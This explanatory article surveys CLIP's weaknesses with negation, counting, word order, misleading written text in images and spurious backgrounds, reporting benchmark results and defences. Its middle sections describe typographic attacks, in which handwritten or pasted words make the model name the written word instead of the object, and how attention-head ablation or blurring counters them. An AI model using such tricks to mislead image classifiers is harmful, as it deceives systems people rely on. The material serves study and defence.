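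The average combines very different accuracies. On one set of photos, OpenAI's CLIP correctly answered 82% of the questions whose correct answer was that something was present, but only 3% of those whose correct answer was that something was absent. An encoder that ignores "not" would behave this way. Given a photo of a dog, it would score "This image does not include a dog" above the correct answer, "This image does not include a cat", because only the first sentence mentions a dog.

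In the other task, the model searches for pictures using queries such as "a beach with no people". Adding a negated statement to ordinary captions lowered the share of searches with the right picture in the top five by only about 7 points for three standard CLIP models. A model can often find the right picture from the rest of the query, however. When Alhamoud and colleagues used generated pictures that differed in a single object, NegCLIP, a model trained to be sensitive to word order, lost 23.0 points.

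*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) also considers search scores an unreliable measure of how well a model handles negation. It identifies a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation. Adjusting CLIP's representations along that direction made it respond better to "no" without further training, which suggests that the text encoder represents the word but gives it too little weight.

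Training on negated captions helps, though less than the headline figures suggest. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on about 30 million such captions, the share of negated searches that returned the right picture in the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. Training on the original captions alone raised it to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain had nothing to do with negation. The multiple-choice task gives clearer evidence, because the negated captions raised the score from 39.2% to 47.3% while the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised the score further to 54.4%.

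A model can also learn negation too narrowly. ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on negated captions, gives "no dog" and "no car" almost the same embedding, so it hardly distinguishes which object is missing. The embeddings should be somewhat close, since most pictures fit both texts, and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) requires an ideal encoder to place two negated texts closer together than "dog" and "car". *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that models trained on captions that wrongly say something visible is absent did worse than plain CLIP on captions that correctly say something is absent. Models trained on the correct captions likewise did worse than plain CLIP on the wrong ones.

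Recent gains on NegBench are modest. In *HANCLIP* (2026), the best model put the right picture first in 46.3% of negated searches, up from 43.8%. Language models that accept pictures also have trouble with negation. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 of them and found that performance fell and then rose as models got larger.

### Counting

The usual counting test for CLIP is CountBench, which has photos of two to ten objects. The model chooses among nine captions that differ only in the number, so random guessing is right about 11% of the time. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports 27.5% accuracy for OpenAI's B/32 model, while *SITUATE* (2026) cites 33% for a CLIP baseline.

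*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced a training method to correct CLIP's counting errors. For each training picture, a program replaces the correct number in the caption with a wrong one, and the model is trained to prefer the original. The two captions differ only in the number, so the model has to use it. According to *SITUATE*, this training raised accuracy to 50%, and to 76% once the researchers had filtered the pictures strictly and balanced small and large numbers.

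The method seems to need a lot of data. *CountCLIP* tried it with 2,000 counting pictures instead of 200,000 and found almost no gain. One run peaked at 28.9% and ended at 26.3%. *CountCLIP* also used batches of five instead of 32,768, so having fewer pictures may not be the only reason.

Newer vision-language models count far better than zero-shot CLIP. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 42.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.0% on a question-and-answer version of CountBench. Newer models still count poorly when a picture mixes several types of object, according to *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025).

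### Which word belongs to which object

*Winoground* (2022) tests whether a model can identify who does what to whom. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model passes an item only if both correct picture-caption matches score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scored at random would pass one item in six on average (16.7%).

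People do much better than CLIP on most kinds of item. Of the 28 items tagged "symbolic", people passed 26 and CLIP B/32 passed one. But people passed only seven of the 17 items tagged "pragmatics", and CLIP again passed one. Some items test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

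*CompoSET* (2026) gives recent scores for two CLIP models of the same size on several such tests.

| Test | What differs | Chance | OpenAI CLIP L/14 | OpenCLIP L/14 (LAION-2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | word order | 16.7% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| ColorSwap | which object has which colour | 16.7% | 6.0% | 24.0% |
| What's Up | where the objects are | 16.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| SugarCrepe | an object, attribute or relation | 50.0% | 79.5% | 81.3% |

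CLIP can score below chance without reversing the meaning of captions. If word order barely changes its scores and one picture fits both captions slightly better than the other picture does, CLIP fails the item every time, while a model with random scores would sometimes pass by luck. *CompoSET* applies the same strict rule to MMVP-VLM, which is why OpenAI's L/14 gets 7.4% there instead of 19.3%.

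Systems that write answers can do much better on Winoground. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports 66.0% for a method that breaks each caption down into objects and relations.

### Tests that don't need the picture

ARO (Attribution, Relation, Order) is a larger test, with over 50,000 examples. In one part, the model chooses between a correct caption and one that swaps the adjectives of two objects. In an example from *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), the correct caption is "a crouching cat and an open door". In another, the model must pick the original caption over scrambled versions of it.

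These questions are flawed because many of the wrong captions, such as one describing an open cat, can be rejected without seeing the picture. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) gave only the captions to GPT-2 large, an old language model, and had it choose the more probable one. It was right on 97% to 98% of the word-order questions and 79.0% of the attribute questions. Six image-text encoders, which were also given the pictures, averaged 31% to 38% on word order and 58.8% on attributes. They averaged 49.9% on relations, about the same as guessing between two captions.

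A model can score high on ARO by learning which captions sound natural, so a high score proves little. The encoders' low scores are still evidence of a weakness, because the encoders failed even with this easy clue available.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this clue in *SugarCrepe*. They used a language model to write fluent wrong captions, then filtered the examples to reduce bias. GPT-2 large scores 44.4% on the resulting benchmark, slightly below chance. Yet *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found that other language models can still tell the right captions from the wrong ones without the picture. Winoground avoids the problem because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other.

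### Training on altered captions

If ordinary training batches rarely contain both "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat", an obvious remedy is to add such captions, which researchers call hard negatives. For example, researchers trained NegCLIP with captions whose words had been rearranged.

Models trained this way improved a lot on the early tests, but Hsieh and colleagues concluded from SugarCrepe that these gains were "hugely overestimated". A model can learn to reject captions that sound odd without learning which object has which attribute. NegCLIP also scored lower than the original CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice task (28.6% against 39.2%).

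A model may also learn that any changed word makes a caption wrong. SugarCrepe++ tests for this by giving each picture two correct captions with different wording, both of which must score higher than a wrong one. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that methods that rely on hard negatives do much worse on this test. Its own method trains the model on individual concepts instead, and improves SigLIP's SugarCrepe score by 7.67%.

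Some of the reported gains may come from overlap between training and test data. Many of these methods train on COCO, and SugarCrepe takes its pictures and captions from COCO too. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that knowledge of the test data may leak into the models this way.

### Effects on naming objects

Class names such as "dog", "teapot" and "viaduct" contain no negation, number or relation, so most of these text errors don't affect them. Ignoring some visual details can even be useful, since the label "dog" is correct whichever way the dog faces. DFN H/14 gets 83.4% on ImageNet even though it fails on about 60% of the MMVP-VLM pairs.

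CLIP can fail on classes with compound names, such as "wooden spoon", because these names depend on which object has the attribute. It can also fail to distinguish classes that differ in state or viewpoint, such as "open valve" and "closed valve", because their image embeddings may be too similar.

People can include negation in a label set without noticing the risk. Someone who wants to find workers without helmets might use the labels "a person with a helmet" and "a person without a helmet". Both mention a helmet, and CLIP may give them nearly the same embedding. "A bare-headed person" avoids the negation and might work better. A classifier trained on the image embeddings of labelled photos avoids the text encoder, but it can work only if those embeddings record whether there is a helmet.

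## Why can writing in a picture override the object?

In early 2021, researchers at OpenAI put handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that CLIP often answered with the word on the label instead of naming the object. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known case, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a paper note. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this use of written words in a scene a typographic attack.

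A typographic attack requires only pen and paper, as OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out, while an adversarial perturbation usually requires a calculation over every pixel. The same error can also occur by accident, when an object stands next to a sign for something else.

To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues pasted text into 1,000 ImageNet validation images, at the same eight places in each. This changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as a success if the top answer changed to the target class.

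| Text in the picture | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Only "shark" appears in the name of its target class, so the other attacks must work through what the text means, or at least through what usually accompanies it. These texts are also probably more effective than words picked at random, because Goh and colleagues found some by looking for parts of the network that react strongly to text, and others by trying out short class names such as "pizza" and "rifle".

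This test used a classifier trained on the CLIP image encoder's outputs for labelled ImageNet photos, not a zero-shot classifier. It still made the errors, so the problem starts in the image encoder.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

A neuron is a number that the network computes from a picture on the way to the embedding, and it "responds" to the picture when that number is high. OpenAI describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so dollar signs written across a photo of a dog can change the answer to "piggy bank".

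In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar response in people. A brain cell responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name. For comparison, Goh and colleagues looked at a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier. It responded to photos of faces but hardly to drawings of faces or to text.

Goh and colleagues also turned single words into pictures and compared the image encoder's output for them. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox", so CLIP responds to both the meaning and the spelling of written words. Its ability to read was limited to the Latin alphabet. The models could recognise Arabic or Chinese script as such, but the researchers found no example of a model connecting a word in those scripts with its meaning.

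### Why captions teach a model to read

People often caption a photo with words that are visible in it, such as the name over a shop or the title of a book. Suppose a training batch contains 50 photos of book covers. An encoder that detects only "a book" can assign the right caption at most one fiftieth of the probability, for a loss of at least log 50 ≈ 3.9 per photo. If it also detects the title, the loss can drop close to zero. Lettering often helps identify the right caption in a batch, unlike word order, which hardly ever matters.

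Training doesn't discourage the model from relying on lettering, because the words in web photos usually match the objects. For example, a jar labeled "honey" contains honey. Photos of an apple with an "iPod" note are rare, and whoever posts one will probably mention the iPod in the caption, so the word still helps the model match the photo to its caption.

Training on captions seems to matter more than the particular loss. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in an early version of CLIP that learned to write captions instead of matching them to images.

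### The SCAM photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) assembled *SCAM*, then the largest collection of photographed typographic attacks. Nine people used nine smartphones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. The 1,162 photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

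The researchers then made two more versions of every photo. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a computer font. The note is in all three versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing, not the paper.

In one test, 99 image-text models, mostly CLIP models and SigLIP relatives, each chose between the object's name and the word written in the picture, so guessing would score 50%. Handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and a computer font lowered it by 36.

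| Model | Training data | No word | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| L/14 | CommonPool XL | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's L/14 scores the handwritten word higher than the object on about 60% of the photos. The difference in cosine similarity can be small, though. In one example, a clock with a "taxi" note gets 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock", but at a logit scale of 100, the two cosines differ by only 0.02.

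A choice between two names is a good test of whether the written word overrides the object, but most label sets are different. If the written word isn't on the list, the note can only raise the score of a related name. A longer list also gives the model other ways to be wrong. The 26 points therefore don't measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose in ordinary use.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words can reliably stand in for handwriting, which would make testing much cheaper. Typed words reveal mostly the same weak spots, but they overstate the effect of handwriting. Among models that were over 90% accurate when no word was added, handwriting produced the wrong answer on an average of 359 photos, and typed words did so on 341 of those. Typed words produced 495 wrong answers in total.

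### Which models are most affected

Training data strongly affects how often writing overrides the object. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten B/16 models that the OpenCLIP team had trained in the same way on different collections, and their accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. A model trained on one version of CommonPool, a web collection, scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's L/14 had rated as close matches, scored 71.2%. Such a filter probably favours pictures that display the words of their own captions, and so passes L/14's weakness on to the model trained on the filtered data.

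Some of the models that are more resistant to misleading writing may just be bad at reading. The B/16 model trained on the largest DataComp collection scored 68.4%, while one trained on a smaller collection scored 80.1%. A model trained on fewer captions has less opportunity to learn what written words mean. It can still tell a clock from a taxi, so the test wouldn't show its other weaknesses.

The image encoder matters too. Most CLIP models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, and the number in a name like "B/16" is the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches preserve finer detail, including letters. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7%, the one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, and three of the four with 14-pixel patches scored about 62% to 63%. The fourth, bigG/14, scored 70.9%. SigLIP models did better than CLIP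 models trained on the same data (75.8% against 69.0%).

Across 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its accuracy on images containing notes. Larger notes reduced accuracy more than smaller ones.

### How a word gets into the embedding

In a vision transformer, every patch has its own vector. One additional vector, the summary token, gathers information from the patches, and the embedding of the whole picture comes from it. (Most papers call it the class token.) Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted sum to the summary token:

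$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} a_t v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is what the head extracts from patch t, where t = 0 is the summary token itself. The weights $a_t$ depend on the picture and add up to 1.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the layer in which written words enter the summary token. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote a wrong class name on each picture. They then trained two simple classifiers on the summary token after each layer, one to name the object and one to name the written word. Accuracy on objects rose gradually across layers. Accuracy on words was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model they tested.

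In the B-size model, the sharp rise came just after a few heads that attend strongly to text. Hufe and colleagues found them by pasting words into 10,000 photos and measuring how much of a head's attention to the patches goes to those with writing on them:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}} a_t}{\sum_{t\ge 1} a_t}$$

If writing covers 10% of the patches, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.1. Most heads showed no preference for text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network.

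When a picture contains no writing, the highest-scoring head tends to put more of its weight on the summary token and so takes little from the patches. Writing shifts the weight to the patches. Some ordinary ImageNet photos also cause this shift, and inspection showed that they contained watermarks or copyright tags.

A head could attend to text without causing any errors, so Hufe and colleagues changed the weights by hand. They set the weight on the summary token to a chosen value α and shrank or stretched the others to fit:

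$$a_0'=\alpha,\qquad a_t'=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_{s\ge 1}a_s}$$

Raising α in the text heads reduced the written word's influence and increased the object's probability, and lowering α had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that these heads carry the word into the embedding.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Dyslexify defends the model by switching off these same heads one at a time, in order of their score, so that they add nothing to the summary token. A head stays off only if this raises accuracy on pictures with wrong words. The procedure stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help. It switches off 8 of 144 heads in the B-size model and 29 of 288 in the L-size model. The model needs no further training.

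The five models that Hufe and colleagues tested gained between 9 and 31 points of accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading notes. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by no more than a point, though the L-size model lost 1.7 points when classifying types of aircraft.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that a head can attend to a patch with writing on it and still pass on something other than the letters. So they examine each head's output, using a small additional network to break it down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. Then they collect the pictures that activate a feature most.

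For a feature that detects Siamese cats, these pictures look alike. For a feature that detects writing, they may be product labels, book covers and watermarks with nothing else in common. The Clarity Score puts a number on this. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings $x_i$ of the N pictures:

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} x_i\cdot x_j$$

Liu and colleagues average the scores of each head's features and switch off the heads whose average is at least one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. This requires no labelled images and no images with words pasted on them. The Clarity Score and a measure of how much the text patches contribute to each feature mostly identified the same late heads as dealing with text.

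The table gives their averages over five CLIP models and includes their rerun of Dyslexify. In the last row, a head is turned off only for pictures where its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

| Method | Ordinary ImageNet pictures | RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | Disentangling (under 200 photos) | Generated signs and labels (5,000 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
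| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score, only when output is large | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The headline improvement of "up to 46.9%" is in percentage points and comes from one model (H/14) on the small Disentangling set, where accuracy rose from 39% to 86%. The same model gained 23.3 points on the 5,000 generated pictures.

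The loss on ordinary pictures was below one point for four of the models but 3.3 points for bigG/14, which is more than the 1% stated in the study's abstract. Switching heads off only when their output is large reduced that loss to 0.4 points but somewhat weakened the protection.

Choosing the right heads matters. Liu and colleagues also switched off the same number of late heads at random, twenty times per model. Accuracy on pictures with misleading words changed by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. For bigG/14, however, the best of the twenty random draws gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 from the Clarity Score.

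Some defenses change the class names instead of the image encoder. Defense-Prefix, a method from 2023, puts a learned token in front of each name. In Hufe and colleagues' comparison on the L-size model, it did better than Dyslexify on one of three sets of misleading notes and worse on the other two. Informal tests in 2021 had already suggested that wording the labels more carefully prevents many of these errors. The embedding of an apple with an "iPod" note must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the apple.

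### What a model loses when it can't read

Writing is often the best clue to what a picture shows. Shop signs probably explain much of CLIP's lead over ResNet-50 on the "tobacco shop" images. Two white bottles may look the same except that one is labeled "sunscreen" and the other "shampoo".

Hufe and colleagues measured the loss by showing the model photos of single words and having it pick the right word from a list. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points. With short lists, the B-size model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The damage hardly shows in ImageNet accuracy, presumably because few ImageNet classes depend on text.

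Liu and colleagues left the effect on reading for later work, but it is probably large as well. When they replaced real words with scrambled letters, nearly the same heads stood out in the B/16 model (a rank correlation of 0.98), and mostly the same ones in H/14 (0.79). These heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, so switching them off should stop the model from reading the sign over the tobacco shop as well as the note on the apple.

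A simpler remedy is to find the text in a picture with a text detector and blur it. Hufe and colleagues tried this, and it beat Dyslexify on all five models, in one case with 79.6% accuracy against 68.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most 0.3 points. However, blurring adds a processing step for every picture, and it also removes useful text, such as a shop sign. The test used typed words, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting. Whoever runs the classifier can choose which pictures to blur.

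Some tasks don't require the classifier to read text. Hufe and colleagues tested how well WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP model for photos of skin lesions, tells benign lesions from malignant ones. Misleading words in the photos lowered its accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the same photos to 81.4% and left accuracy on photos without the words about the same.

Large language models that accept pictures come closer to the ideal of reading the note and still naming the object. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests on the handwritten notes, OpenAI's L/14 encoder for larger images scored 33.9% by itself. LLaVA models that use the same encoder scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 96.8%. LLaVA doesn't depend on a single embedding, so its language model can find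 the clock in one part of the picture and the word in another.

### Models trained without captions

Goh and colleagues write that typographic attacks work only on models with neurons that respond to both a thing and its name. The face neuron in Inception v1 fits this claim. So does the generated picture of the words "space bar" in front of outer space, which misled CLIP but not ConvNeXt-B.

However, labelled training doesn't protect a classifier that uses CLIP's image encoder, as the "trash" pictures showed. An ordinary supervised classifier can also come to rely on lettering if many training photos of a class contain it, but its training does much less to teach it what words mean in general.

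The evidence on DINOv2 is indirect. Liu and colleagues noticed that the Clarity Score stopped working when they pasted the same few words into many pictures, because CLIP gave pictures with the same word similar embeddings. When they computed the score from DINOv2 embeddings of the same pictures, it worked as before. They attribute this to DINOv2 being trained without language.

In its present form, SCAM can't test whether handwriting misleads DINOv2, because choosing between two names requires a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks. One could train a simple classifier on DINOv2's embeddings of ordinary photos, then test it on the photos with and without the handwriting. If the handwriting rarely changes the classifier's answers, DINOv2 would make a better reference model than a second CLIP model for finding typographic errors.

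## When do background or colour decide the answer?

Background and colour, like lettering, can outweigh the object in a picture. Most photos of polar bears show snow or ice, and most eggplants in photos are purple. A model that relies on the snow or the purple to identify the class will make mistakes on a polar bear in a meadow or a yellow eggplant. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature, because it accompanies the class in the training data but doesn't define it.

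### Why captions teach a model the background

The loss rewards any clue that helps match a picture to its caption. Ice is an obvious clue to "polar bear on the ice", and it helps in much the same way when the caption is only "polar bear", because a picture with ice in it is more likely to have that caption than "parrot". Training therefore moves the embedding of "polar bear" towards pictures of ice as well as pictures of bears.

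In an invented example, an image of a polar bear on snow has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "polar bear" and 0.26 with "brown bear". At a logit scale of 100, CLIP gives "polar bear" 98%. With the same animal on grass, the cosines are 0.27 and 0.28, and CLIP gives "brown bear" 73%. The new background changes the answer, although neither cosine moves by more than 0.03.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, worked out a simplified case mathematically. (They are not the group that designed the MAD competition.) Each picture belongs to one of two classes and consists of two noisy numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. The background matches the class with probability p. When it belongs to the other class instead, the error rate of the trained model is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution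 and

$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma_a^2+2-2\mu_b\,p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_a^2)^2\sigma_a^2+(2\mu_b\,p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the strength of the background signal, the animal's signal has strength 1, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the noise in the animal and background signals. With $\mu_b=2$, $\sigma_a=1$, $\sigma_b=0.5$ and p close to 1, κ is −0.4. The model then misclassifies at least 66% of the pictures with the wrong background, but correctly classifies at least 98% of those with the usual background.

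The proof assumes linear encoders, a simplified loss, and a background that is clearer than the animal and almost always matches it. Under those conditions, the contrastive loss does not stop the model from relying on the background.

In a test by Wang and colleagues, training captions that named both an object and its background colour did not teach CLIP to separate the two. They further trained OpenAI's B/16 model on nine kinds of object, each usually shown on a background of one particular colour. With captions of the form "a photo of {name}", accuracy was 97.9% on pictures with the usual colours and 21% after the colours changed. When the captions also named the background colour, accuracy after the change was 1.7%, similar to the 1.3% from ordinary supervised training.

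### Animals in unusual places

The same researchers built CounterAnimal to look for this error in real photos. They downloaded recent photos of many ImageNet animals, 300 to 800 per animal, from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear photos and labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

Next, they ran a CLIP B/32 model trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the photos with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

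The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. For dung beetles, it was 56.9% on earth and 17.0% on a person's hand.

Wang and colleagues defined the two groups by the model's accuracy, although people often describe them as common and uncommon habitats, as *SwordBench* (2026) does. To check separately how common each background was, Wang and colleagues looked at 100 pictures per animal from LAION-5B. For polar bears, for example, they counted 17 on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, sometimes by only a few pictures, and the hard one was more frequent for seven, including the arctic fox and the beaver.

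### Larger models and better data

Every CLIP model they tested did worse on the hard photos. The table shows some of the results, together with three supervised ImageNet classifiers.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 (used to choose the photos) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
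| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

Larger models lost less accuracy, and so did models trained on the strictly filtered DataComp and DFN collections. More data without better filtering hardly helped. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, about five times as much data, reduced the drop by 0.9 points for B/16 and 1.6 points for L/14.

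An unusual background roughly doubles the error rate of both OpenAI's L/14 and the DFN model. L/14's error rate rises from about 15% on the easy photos to 30% on the hard ones, and the DFN model's rises from 9% to 19%. The DFN model is more accurate on both groups and loses fewer percentage points, but its errors grow by a similar proportion.

The supervised classifiers seem to do better than CLIP. OpenAI's CLIP L/14 and the supervised ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on the easy photos, but the ViT-B/16 is 4.7 points more accurate on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds.

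### Photos selected because CLIP fails on them

However, a CLIP model's accuracy determined which background counted as hard. Some of its low accuracies come from quirks of that one model, so a model of another kind will tend to do better on the same photos. The B/32 model used for the selection also has the largest drop. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 prompt templates cut its drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points, so the selection partly reflected quirks of a single template.

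To test this, the researchers repeated the selection with a supervised ResNet-50 in place of CLIP.

| Model | Drop on photos selected with CLIP | Drop on photos selected with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 (LAION-400M) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP B/16 (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP L/14 (OpenAI) | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP L/14 (LAION-2B) | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 10.0 | 18.4 |
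| ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet) | 8.1 | 14.4 |

The comparison now favours CLIP. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since models trained on LAION and on ImageNet learn different spurious features. That is probably part of the reason. But apart from the B/32 model, the CLIP models in this table lose about as much accuracy on one set as on the other, while the supervised classifiers lose nearly twice as much on the photos selected with ResNet-50. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP models make errors on these photos, but it can't show which family depends more on backgrounds.

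It is fairer to compare models on photos that no model was used to select. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) did this with ImageNet photos labelled for background in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. CLIP and non-CLIP models with the same overall accuracy did about equally well on these photos. Among the CLIP models, those trained on OpenAI's data did better than those trained on LAION.

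### How much of the drop comes from the background?

An animal in a tree may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an odd pose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photos, put them on plain grey and enlarged them. For OpenAI's L/14, the gap between easy and hard photos shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. Enlarging the animals may also account for some of the reduction.

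Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute an even smaller share of errors to the background. They grouped the patches of each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from the image encoder and measured how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly outside the animal. For a B/16 model, these made up 6.2% of errors on easy photos and 7.3% on hard photos. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

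The model got 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong, a gap of 14.5 points. By this count, background-driven errors explain only about 1.4 of those points. The method probably undercounts them, because an error counts as one about the animal if the model relies mostly on the spotted coat, even if the grass tips a close decision towards "cheetah".

Showing the same object in front of different backgrounds avoids much of this problem. Waterbirds is a test with two classes, water birds and land birds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the water birds in front of water and 70.1% in front of land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% in front of land and 90.5% in front of water.

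Agarwal and colleagues tested more kinds of object, using an image-editing model to put 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The B/16 model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and three lost more than 50 points. Editing can also damage the object, so the change of setting may not account for all of this loss.

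These results leave little doubt that backgrounds can change CLIP's answer, but they explain only part of the gap in CounterAnimal. They may also be a smaller problem than other errors. *From What to How* (2025) examined more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models and found the models more robust than linear classifiers to spurious features, but much worse on ambiguous names and on writing in the picture.

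Cutting the object out of its background can also reduce these errors. Rubinstein and colleagues used this method to raise L/14's accuracy on the weakest group in Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. But a picture usually contains several objects, and they used the correct label to choose which one to keep. When they chose the object by how confidently a group of models classified it, accuracy rose only to 86.8%. On ImageNet-9, a test with swapped backgrounds, that automatic choice lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

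### Fruit in unusual colours

A colour that nearly always accompanies a class can mislead a model in the same way. Gare, Shi and colleagues tested this with 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026). They combined each name with nine colours to get phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images per phrase and removed irrelevant ones by hand. OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP correctly classified 81.02% of ordinary test photos but 51.25% of the 6,050 colour variants. It tended to label a yellow eggplant as another yellow thing, such as a lemon.

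Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the two sets differ in other ways. The colour variants include drawings and artificially coloured fruit, and they come from a different source than the ordinary photos. The variants also include usual colours, such as green apples, which presumably makes the set easier than one with only unusual colours. Recolouring the ordinary test photos would isolate the effect of colour.

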